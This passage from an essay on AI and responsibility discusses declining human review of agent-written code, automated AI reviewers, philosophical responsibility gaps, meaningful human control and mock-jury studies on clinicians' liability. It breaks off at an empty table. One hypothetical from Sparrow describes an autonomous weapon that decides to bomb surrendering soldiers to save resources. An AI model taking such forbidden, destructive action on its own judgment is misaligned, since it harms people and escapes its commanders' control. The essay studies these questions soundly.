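The number of commented reviews grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. If a comment is a sign that someone has engaged with the code, this pattern is consistent with a fixed *H*. Comments are an imperfect sign, because a careful reader may find nothing to say and automated reviewers may already have raised the obvious points.

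The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If reading time grew in proportion, the 30-minute review in the example would take 52 minutes, and *H* would fall from 12 a day to about 7.

However, human checking continued, whereas it should have disappeared if the company had passed a sharp threshold. Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The company coped mainly by letting more changes bypass human reviewers. By early 2026 it was using AI review and automatic approval for some changes, which left them without a named approver.

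### Public projects give conflicting answers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

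The researchers think that habit and growing workload explain this better than justified trust does. But they had no measure of the agents' code quality, and reviewers *should* approve more code if it is getting better. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval, so it is hard to call this rubber-stamping.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, a straight line fitted the rise in approvals better than a series of sudden steps. The comments that reviewers did write were no less specific or varied than before. These findings count against a sudden collapse at a threshold, but not decisively. Reviewers might each reach a threshold at a different time, which would look gradual on average, and the study tracked their experience with agents' code, not their daily workload.

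In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61% of agents' pull requests received no review, though much of this reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests and 35% of the people's went without review. A human reviewer took part in almost the same share of each, 30% for agents and 31% for people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's changes.

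Human review of agents' code may be recovering. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for people's code. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had given the agent the task. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if these developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors checking their own work. They know what the agent was supposed to do, which is part of capacity, but may share its misunderstanding of the task.

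Together, these studies support the claim that human attention is limited and that organisations use it more sparingly when AI produces more code. They don't show that review collapses at a particular ratio, and public projects seem to have restored some of the human review they had skipped.

### Has the software got worse?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, there was no sign that unread changes caused a sudden drop in quality. Serious trouble should have led engineers to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. These measures can miss slow damage, such as code that works but is hard to maintain.

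Automated reviewers may explain part of this. They covered about 84% of pull requests at the company by the end, up from 19%. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers on changes in which people had later confirmed a bug. Counting only its five most important comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier.

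The automated reviewer found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because the original review had missed those bugs. An automated reviewer with different weaknesses from a human's could therefore catch faults that a second person would miss.

But performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions of a change. The test didn't measure how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

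Romanchuk and Bondar reject the idea that an AI reviewer can fill the vacuum, saying that handing approval to the system makes the vacuum official. Their definition refers to any "entity", so an AI reviewer that understood a change and had the right to approve it might seem to qualify. But their concern is that no one can be held to account, which remains true even if the AI reviewer catches more bugs.

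Evidence from actual outages is weaker still. Amazon's shopping site failed for some customers in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported that an internal document linked a series of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off such changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a rule. Fortune (2026) adds that the reference to AI was gone from the document by the time managers met to discuss it.

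Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune quotes the company as saying that none involved AI-written code and that, in the one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the engineer acted on AI output without adequately checking it, but nothing in the account suggests that there were too many decisions to check. A sign-off rule would have given senior engineers more authority, but they could have checked the changes only if they also had time to read them.

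### Making changes easier to check

A company can also raise *H* by making each change easier to understand. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-authored changes outright, but wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, and evidence beyond passing tests. They also wanted someone to answer questions and look after the code once it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

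Most respondents to the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored changes less than changes written by people. This may be consistent with the rising approvals in public projects, since reviewers can start out wary and relax later. The survey also relied on respondents' own accounts of their behavior, which may differ from what they did.

Better explanations have a limited effect. If they cut the review time in the example from 30 minutes to 20, *H* would rise from 12 to 18 a day, still far short of 60.

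*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers specify human oversight before they build a system, as they already do for security and privacy. In its method, designers first describe how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see. They then list the people involved, with each person's authority and way of working with the system. Next, they compare each role with the system to find where someone has responsibility without enough control or information. Finally, they write requirements to close those gaps.

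One example is an AI assistant that reviews contracts at a law firm. It flags risky clauses and suggests new wording, but people can rarely trace its suggestions to a legal rule. A paralegal approves or edits the suggestions, and a senior lawyer supervises. The paralegal is responsible for the wording but can judge it only by whether it looks plausible. The senior lawyer has an even less direct view and may not feel responsible for what the assistant does. A suitable requirement would be that the assistant show the rule or precedent behind each suggestion, so that the paralegal has something to check.

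In a user study, experts rated the requirements written with this method higher than those from an established method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and the researchers haven't tried the method on a real industrial project. The experts rated only the documents, so the study doesn't show that the method helps anyone oversee a system better.

The method has a more basic weakness if Romanchuk and Bondar are right about workload. Mao and colleagues treat workload as optional and leave it out of the contract example, so a paralegal with 12 contracts a day would get the same list of requirements as one with 60. A firm using the method could add a daily limit on how many contracts one person may approve and a rule for handling the rest.

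## Whether anyone is responsible for a harm nobody foresaw

When a reviewer approves code without reading it, the company could have slowed its agents down or hired more reviewers. It is harder to say what anyone should have done differently when a machine causes harm even though everyone involved seems to have acted properly. Assigning duties more carefully won't get rid of such cases if there are many of them, but if they are rare, "nobody could have known" is usually a poor excuse.

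### A machine that rewrites its own rules

The philosophical debate about such cases began with an argument by a programmer who later turned to philosophy. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. When a machine learns from experience, nobody has enough knowledge of its behaviour or enough control over it.
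3. Therefore such machines cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The operating manual for an ordinary product divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. It specifies what the product will do, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the product does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. The manual can be unwritten, as with a candle. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

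No manual can list what a machine will do after it has changed its own rules. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of the design. In another example, a robot dog that has learned to gallop to save its battery runs into a child.

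Programmers also can no longer check such a machine by reading its code. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. If it keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date.

Matthias thought society could not do without these machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws rather than give them up.

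Not all of Matthias's examples involve unforeseen harm. One is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They may have a good justification for this, but they could foresee that it would frighten some healthy patients. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers.

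Some systems become unreliable without rewriting their own rules. The sepsis score that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate even though its model and threshold stayed the same throughout. For a system like that, the second premise has to rest on the opacity of the model and on changes in patients and records. A hospital can measure many of those changes.

### Weapons that choose their targets

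In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources; it has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who could be charged instead.

If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. The programmers also determine less of what the weapon does as it makes more of its own choices, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.

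Armies already hold commanding officers responsible for shells that land off target, so the officer seems a better candidate. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but thinks it would be unfair to blame an officer for the choices of a weapon that really selects its own targets. He argues that the machine can't be blamed either, because blame makes sense only if punishment is possible, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable machine will have.

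Sparrow's conclusion is stricter than Matthias's. He holds that respect for the enemy requires that someone can be responsible for each death in a war. Accidents sometimes make this impossible, but he thinks an army should not use a weapon that *typically* does. He thinks having a human approve each attack would help only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and the enemy can disrupt the radio link.

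Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. Most people would hold an officer responsible if he armed a child who then killed civilians, so the paper argues that an officer who sends out a robot should be held responsible too. The officer is certainly to blame for arming the child, but Sparrow's argument is about the killings, and it is less clear that the officer is as much to blame for those as if he had ordered them.

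In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Accepting blame in advance doesn't make someone deserve it, but a volunteer has less reason to call the punishment unfair. A general who has to accept this responsibility also has a strong reason to turn down an unreliable weapon.

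### How much someone has to foresee

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for things they no longer control. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment and had not known that a seizure was coming, but had chosen to drive knowing that one might come. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can say when or where.

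Responsibility in this example still requires knowledge and control, but the driver had both when making an earlier decision. Knowingly deploying something unpredictable can therefore be negligent, depending on how serious the danger is, what precautions people take and what they gain from deploying it. A driver whose medication has prevented seizures for ten years may be acting reasonably, and so may a hospital that uses an imperfect score and tells its staff how often the score fails.

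Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only as rates. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, can be responsible for hitting a child without having known which child, if any, would run into the road.

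The disagreement is about how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted that this patient would get a wrong score on this night, and although everybody knows that software sometimes fails, that is too general to act on. A reasonable test is whether the people involved could have described the danger well enough to know what to check or change. "An update may rename a field that the model needs" passes this test. If nobody could have described the danger that well, a real gap in blame can remain, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that this could happen when the consequences are unforeseeable.

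### Answering for something without being to blame

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, defends the common-sense view that people are responsible even for harms nobody foresaw. In one of the thesis's examples, robots in a care home help residents to stand up, adapting to each person's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes a robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. The robot's makers had worked with physical therapists to make it safe.

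Porter first asks whether the harm is attributable to someone, so that it makes sense to judge them for it, and then whether they deserve blame. Delegating a task is enough for attribution, even though the people who delegate it then lose much of their knowledge and control. They include whoever hands over the task on the spot and those who designed the system and approved it for the task. They deserve blame if they were negligent, ignored moral values when assessing the risk, or accepted a risk that the purpose did not justify. Relieving care workers of heavy lifting might justify a small risk. The injury would then be attributable to the manager and the makers, but they would not deserve blame.

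A defender of Matthias could accept all this and point out that there is still nobody to blame. But Porter's account narrows the problem, because an investigator can ask whether the home had a good enough reason to use the robot, rather than whether anyone could have predicted its movement.

It can be hard to say who delegated a task to a system. A nurse whose hospital requires her to answer sepsis alerts may never have decided to delegate anything to the software. Treating her as a delegator because she was using it when it failed would hold her responsible for management's decision.

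Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that people may be blameless for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers must still take responsibility for it. He compares them to parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy. Parents who only criticised the child, as a stranger might, would have misunderstood what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, and thinks that developers have a similarly special connection to the systems they build.

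He prefers this to assigning responsibility through legal or professional rules. The law can make farmers pay for damage by their livestock without deciding whether they did anything wrong, so a similar rule for AI would leave the moral question open. Vicarious responsibility doesn't identify who is to blame either, but it gives people duties after a harm, such as apologising and repairing, which may matter more to a patient's family than blame. However, it is less clear who the "parents" are when one company builds a sepsis model and a hospital sets the threshold, connects the data and decides who sees the alerts.

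### Many hands and whole organisations

Harms without an obvious culprit are much older than AI. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design contributed too. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats it as a problem of knowledge, because several people were responsible and it is hard to work out how much responsibility each had. This differs from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

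Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and companies can produce real gaps in blame without any AI, because each person may have a legitimate excuse. This seems right for at least some cases. Suppose a vendor mentions a renamed field deep in its release notes, an IT analyst skims them, and a committee has not asked which fields its model uses. Each has made a small mistake of a kind people make every week. If a patient dies as a result, the combined blame for these mistakes may not be proportionate to the death.

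The organisation itself might then be responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who discussed the ferry disaster in 2007, argued that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally important choice, can judge the options, and can act on that judgement. A hospital arguably meets these conditions. Its IT department may know that a field has changed, while its sepsis committee knows that the model uses that field. No employee knows both facts, but the hospital could have arranged for one group to tell the other.

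If responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, as Sparrow argues when he excuses machines, then a hospital can't be responsible any more than a drone can. People who blame companies must either reject that condition or point out that a company has members who can feel shame, lose their jobs and change how it works. Blaming only "the hospital" may let those members off too easily, especially if an insurer pays.

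### Gaps that people might accept

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare autonomous systems to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They argue that society could tolerate AI failures in the same way, as long as the technology reduces total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

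*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that some purposes of blame can be achieved without blaming anyone. A programmer may be able to repair a faulty system so that the harm doesn't happen again, and a funeral can affirm the worth of the person who died. Repair depends on somebody noticing the fault and having the job of correcting it, and the hospitals that Owens and colleagues studied often lacked such a person.

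John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails someone, and having to choose is a heavy burden. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients faces such a choice. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare the doctor part of that burden, but only if people then don't hold the doctor responsible for the result.

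Danaher's argument applies only to a narrow range of cases. When a sepsis score misses a patient, no one at the bedside has sacrificed her to save somebody else. The closest thing to a tragic choice comes earlier, when a committee sets the alert threshold and trades missed cases against false alarms. The committee makes that choice openly and can explain it, and a patient's family would have good reason to object if the committee tried to pass the decision to the software.

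### The radiologist who trusted the better judge

The medical debate often concerns a doctor who uses AI sensibly and still harms a patient. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

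Whether the radiologist did anything wrong depends on how likely the tumour was to be malignant. Suppose that half of such tumours are malignant, that he is right about 90% of both malignant and benign ones and the AI about 95%, and that their errors are unrelated. When he thinks a tumour is malignant and the AI classifies it as benign, there is still a 32% chance of cancer. Skipping a biopsy at those odds would be a bad decision, even though the AI is more accurate than he is. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%, and skipping the biopsy could be reasonable, so it would be unclear whether anyone was to blame for a missed cancer.

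Some philosophers see no gap even there. Daniel Tigard argues that doctors' own decisions are often opaque too, for instance because of unconscious bias, and that people hold them responsible anyway. Ezio Di Nucci argues that someone who delegates a task remains responsible for the result. Others reply that the doctor met the accepted standard of care, so nobody did wrong. Lang and colleagues think this last reply assumes what it has to prove, that the standard is good enough. They also think it odd to give the radiologist all the blame for a judgement he reached with a machine.

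In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) suggests that the two sides partly mean different things by responsibility. He draws on Maximilian Kiener's view that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they are blameless. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that no one would expect behind it owes neither, because there was no duty to guard against breaking vases.

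Doctors have a duty to protect their patients, so the radiologist owes an explanation. "I relied on a tool that is more accurate than I am" may be a good one. Giubilini argues that anyone who still sees a responsibility gap must have a further duty in mind, such as guaranteeing a minimum level of diagnostic accuracy, and should say what it is. This resolves much of the dispute, though it won't satisfy people who think someone should be blamed for a preventable death.

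Lang and colleagues accept that there are gaps and want people to fill them voluntarily, a process that Danaher calls "responsibilisation". They divide the work among those who chose to build and use an opaque system:

- Clinicians and hospitals should explain the AI's part in a diagnosis, and should acknowledge and make up for past harm.
- Developers should anticipate where the system will go wrong, and should correct it after errors.

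On their account, refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, because nobody involved is at fault for the particular error, yet all of them knowingly accepted a system whose errors they could not fully predict or explain. The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed the patient.

The proposal avoids making one doctor responsible for everything, and it gives each party a task, which is better than a vague promise to share the blame. But it relies on the developer to anticipate and correct problems, and a developer won't know that one hospital has renamed a field or adopted a new billing practice unless the hospital tells it. For a sepsis score, the hospital would have to do much of that work.

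### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of this debate goes wrong by treating responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | More people are involved, and the system is harder to predict, so each has a better excuse | An avoidable crash of an automated car that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
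| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to those affected | Opaque models and trade secrets hide the reasons | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify decisions to the public | Discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors | Contractors for US states that can't or won't explain errors in welfare decisions |
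| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Duties are unfamiliar, training is poor, or superiors apply pressure | A technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting harm from her product isn't her job |

The gap in active responsibility differs from the others because it exists before anyone is hurt. It can also affect people who know their duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

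They criticise Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists" who treat a gap in culpability as new and unsolvable. The label fits Sparrow's view of autonomous weapons better than it fits Matthias, who called for new moral practices and laws. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he also suggested handling the gap with Bernd Stahl's idea of "quasi-responsibility", which means treating a machine as responsible without claiming that it is a moral agent.

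They call Simpson and Müller "deflationists", and object that the comparison with bridges skips the difficult part, which is deciding what reasonable care involves. Engineers broadly agree on this for bridges, but there is no such agreement for AI. A standard of "as low as technologically feasible" would also leave engineers to decide how much risk the public should accept. Courts once relied on doctors' opinions in a similar way when judging medical negligence, but moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or unreasonable.

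Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that a technical or legal measure can solve the problem alone. An explainable system may be intelligible only to a few experts after an accident, which doesn't help the person who had to prevent it. Explainability isn't always necessary for blame, either. A commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that nobody can predict is culpable because he knew it was unpredictable. Compensation rules help victims, but they don't address carelessness that happens not to hurt anyone, and a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Matthias has come to a similar view. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

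### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as the remedy, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed their version in 2018. This version applies to the machine together with the people and organisations around it, and has two conditions.

*Tracking* means that this whole arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Having a person at the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A driverless car with its own lane and readable signs could satisfy the condition. *Tracing* means that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and can fulfil that responsibility.

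Tracking extends responsibility for the Uber crash in Tempe beyond the operator. Uber meant to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona allowed this because it wanted to attract technology companies. Their aims helped determine what the car was doing on that road, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that Uber and Arizona share some moral blame and owe the victim's family an explanation. Tracing protects the operator from blame for things she had no fair chance to prevent.

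Tracing resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's requirement that someone have both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. Tracing is easier to satisfy in one respect, because the person may be a designer or manager who never sees the individual decision.

Tracking is harder to apply because the relevant people may want different things. Nurses want fewer false alarms, patients with early sepsis want more sensitive alerts, and the finance department may want neither if it means hiring staff. A system can't respond fully to all of them, and the tracking condition provides no way to rank their reasons. Both conditions are also more useful for designing a system than for assigning blame after a death. If a hospital ran a score that nobody properly understood, the tracing condition implies that it should not have done so, but someone still has to work out who is to blame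 for running it.

### Three failures of a sepsis score

A hospital has tested its sepsis score on its own patients, checks it every month and tells staff to use their own judgement as well. One night an unusual combination of test results produces a low score, and a septic patient gets antibiotics hours late. No one could have predicted this particular error, and Matthias would see a responsibility gap here. But if the hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, it expected the score to miss the other 40%. It could plan for missed cases without knowing which patients they would be.

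On Porter's account, the missed case is attributable to the people who chose and built the system, but they deserve blame only if its benefits didn't justify the risk or they took too few precautions. On Giubilini's account, the doctor owes the family an explanation. If the precautions were good, there may be nobody to blame, as with many medical deaths that don't involve AI. A deeper responsibility gap would require a *kind* of failure that nobody could usefully have described beforehand. Such a failure is possible, but a hospital can't claim one just because the individual error was unexpected.

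**A known kind of drift that no one had to monitor.** Suppose the score becomes steadily less accurate for eight months, and several patients come to harm. The interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that specialists widely know about drift. The hospital has the data to measure it, but nobody does because nobody has been told to.

The second premise of Matthias's argument is false here, since the people who put the score into use could have known about the drift and controlled its effects. Someone approved the score without making sure that anybody would monitor it. If assigning that work was part of their job, they are open to blame for not doing it, even if the IT analyst was innocent. The case can look like a gap in blame because the analyst was responsible for the servers, the nurses for their patients, and the committee for choosing the product, and each can truthfully say that monitoring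 was someone else's job, or no one's.

This is more accurately called a failure of active responsibility. The failure was complete on the day the score went live with nobody assigned to monitor it, months before it hurt anyone, and would have been the same if no patient had been harmed. A search for someone to blame can begin only after harm occurs, but an auditor could have found in the first week that nobody was monitoring the score.

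A gap in blame could also remain if no one in the hospital had the job of assigning such duties, or if the person who had it could not reasonably have known about drift. The hospital as a whole would then be the best candidate for blame, because it chose to use a tool without finding out what the tool required. A small hospital might answer that it couldn't afford an analyst. That is a good excuse for not monitoring the score, but a poor one for using it unmonitored, unless patients would have been worse off without it.

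In the last version, a dashboard shows that a laboratory result is missing from most scores. An analyst has a duty to report this, understands what it means and could reach the committee within an hour, but puts off reporting it for three weeks. Because the analyst has knowledge, control and a clear duty, this is ordinary negligence, and it makes no difference that the system is an AI.

The verdict changes if the dashboard produced 200 warnings that week, nearly all of them false, and the analyst had time to investigate ten. The hospital still assigned the duty and the analyst still ignored a correct warning, but the tracing condition is not met, because no one in that post could have carried out the duty. Most of the blame should move to whoever knew how many warnings there were and left one person to deal with them.

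## Who is blamed afterwards, and what blame does to oversight

A hospital could discipline the analyst who ignored one correct warning among 200 without examining other causes. The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for an operator who absorbs the moral and legal blame when a whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how a system divides up control and how the press covers an accident.

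Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that removes heat from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators, facing many alarms at once, thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

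Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The president's commission later wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. The operators did make it worse, but nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, and they had to infer a crucial water level from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

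Much of the early coverage drew on press releases from the plant's managers and the nuclear regulator, both of whom had a stake in who was blamed. An Associated Press report did mention the poor design of the control room, but only at the end.

Elish accepts that the operators contributed to the accident but argues that they got too large a share of the blame. Her claim is hard to test because someone first has to decide how much blame they deserved. The Tempe crash is a less clear case because the operator, who was charged while Uber was not, had broken a rule.

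### The clinician's double bind

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that doctors and nurses have become a moral crumple zone for software companies. The companies present their products as advice. An IBM consultant, for example, said that Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for a patient, made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. If a patient is harmed, the doctor has to answer for following or rejecting the advice.

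A doctor who disagrees with the AI is in a double bind, because either of them could be wrong and nothing on the screen shows which. With the accuracies assumed earlier (90% for the radiologist and 95% for the AI), they disagree in 140 of every 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 95 of those and the doctor in 45. If she always defers to the AI, she will harm some of the 45 patients she had judged correctly. If she always trusts her own judgement, she will be wrong about the other 95, and each of those patients can point to a correct warning that she ignored. Deferring is better for patients overall, but she can still be blamed when the AI is wrong.

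The doctor may not be free to avoid the problem by ignoring the AI. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which NICE, Britain's health guidance body, has approved the system, the hospital has paid for it, her insurer expects her to use it, and the patient has asked for it.

Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit harms a doctor's career and private life even though her employer usually covers the damages. They add that suing her gives the software company no reason to make its product safer. Companies have sometimes knowingly sold faulty products because paying claims cost less than fixing the fault.

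A second objection is that spotting bad advice is part of a senior doctor's job. But she can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning, whereas many AI systems can't give a meaningful explanation. The hospital also bought the system to notice things she can't, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would be weaker if AI systems could explain themselves adequately, but they doubt this will happen, because a full explanation of a complex system may be too long for anyone to absorb.

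The double bind is probably less severe with a sepsis score than with a treatment ranking, because a nurse can gather her own evidence by looking at the patient, taking a temperature and ordering a blood test. Smith and colleagues conclude that clinicians and software companies should share responsibility, but this leaves out the hospital, which may have set the alert threshold and decided how many patients each nurse looks after.

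### What mock jurors decided

Mock-jury experiments have tested part of the double bind. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about missed bleeding in the brain and 682 about a missed cancer.

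Each person read one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some gave the AI's error rates.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that when a radiologist and an AI had both missed an abnormality, participants were as likely to side with the radiologist as when there was no AI. If the AI had found the abnormality, they sided with the patient more often. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they look wrong, which means more tests and treatment for healthy people. The experiment did not cover lawsuits over needless treatment, so it does not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

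Participants sided with the patient against the radiologist less often when they knew what share of the AI's warnings were false, or what share of its all-clears were wrong. This makes sense, because ignoring a warning looks much less careless if most such warnings are false. A hospital that measures its AI's accuracy may therefore protect its doctors from blame, whereas the strategic ignorance that Owens and colleagues describe could expose them to more of it.

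A second experiment had 282 participants, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. They judged a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often after a "double read", in which the radiologist interprets the scan alone first and again after seeing the AI's result, than after a single read.

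The radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed, so the extra care made no difference to the patient. Judging people by their care as well as by the outcome is reasonable, but a second reading that took five seconds would leave the same record as a thorough one. The same is true of the code approvals that Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review.

These experiments give only limited support to the idea that liability falls mainly on clinicians. Participants read a short account and judged one defendant, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. They could not find against the software company or the hospital. Bernstein also warns in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI, and of human liability when AI is involved, are changing quickly.

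### When people can blame the machine

The results look different when people can also hold the AI responsible. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to read one of three versions of a case in which a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were on seven-point scales.

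| Role of the AI | Role of the human | Human's control | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
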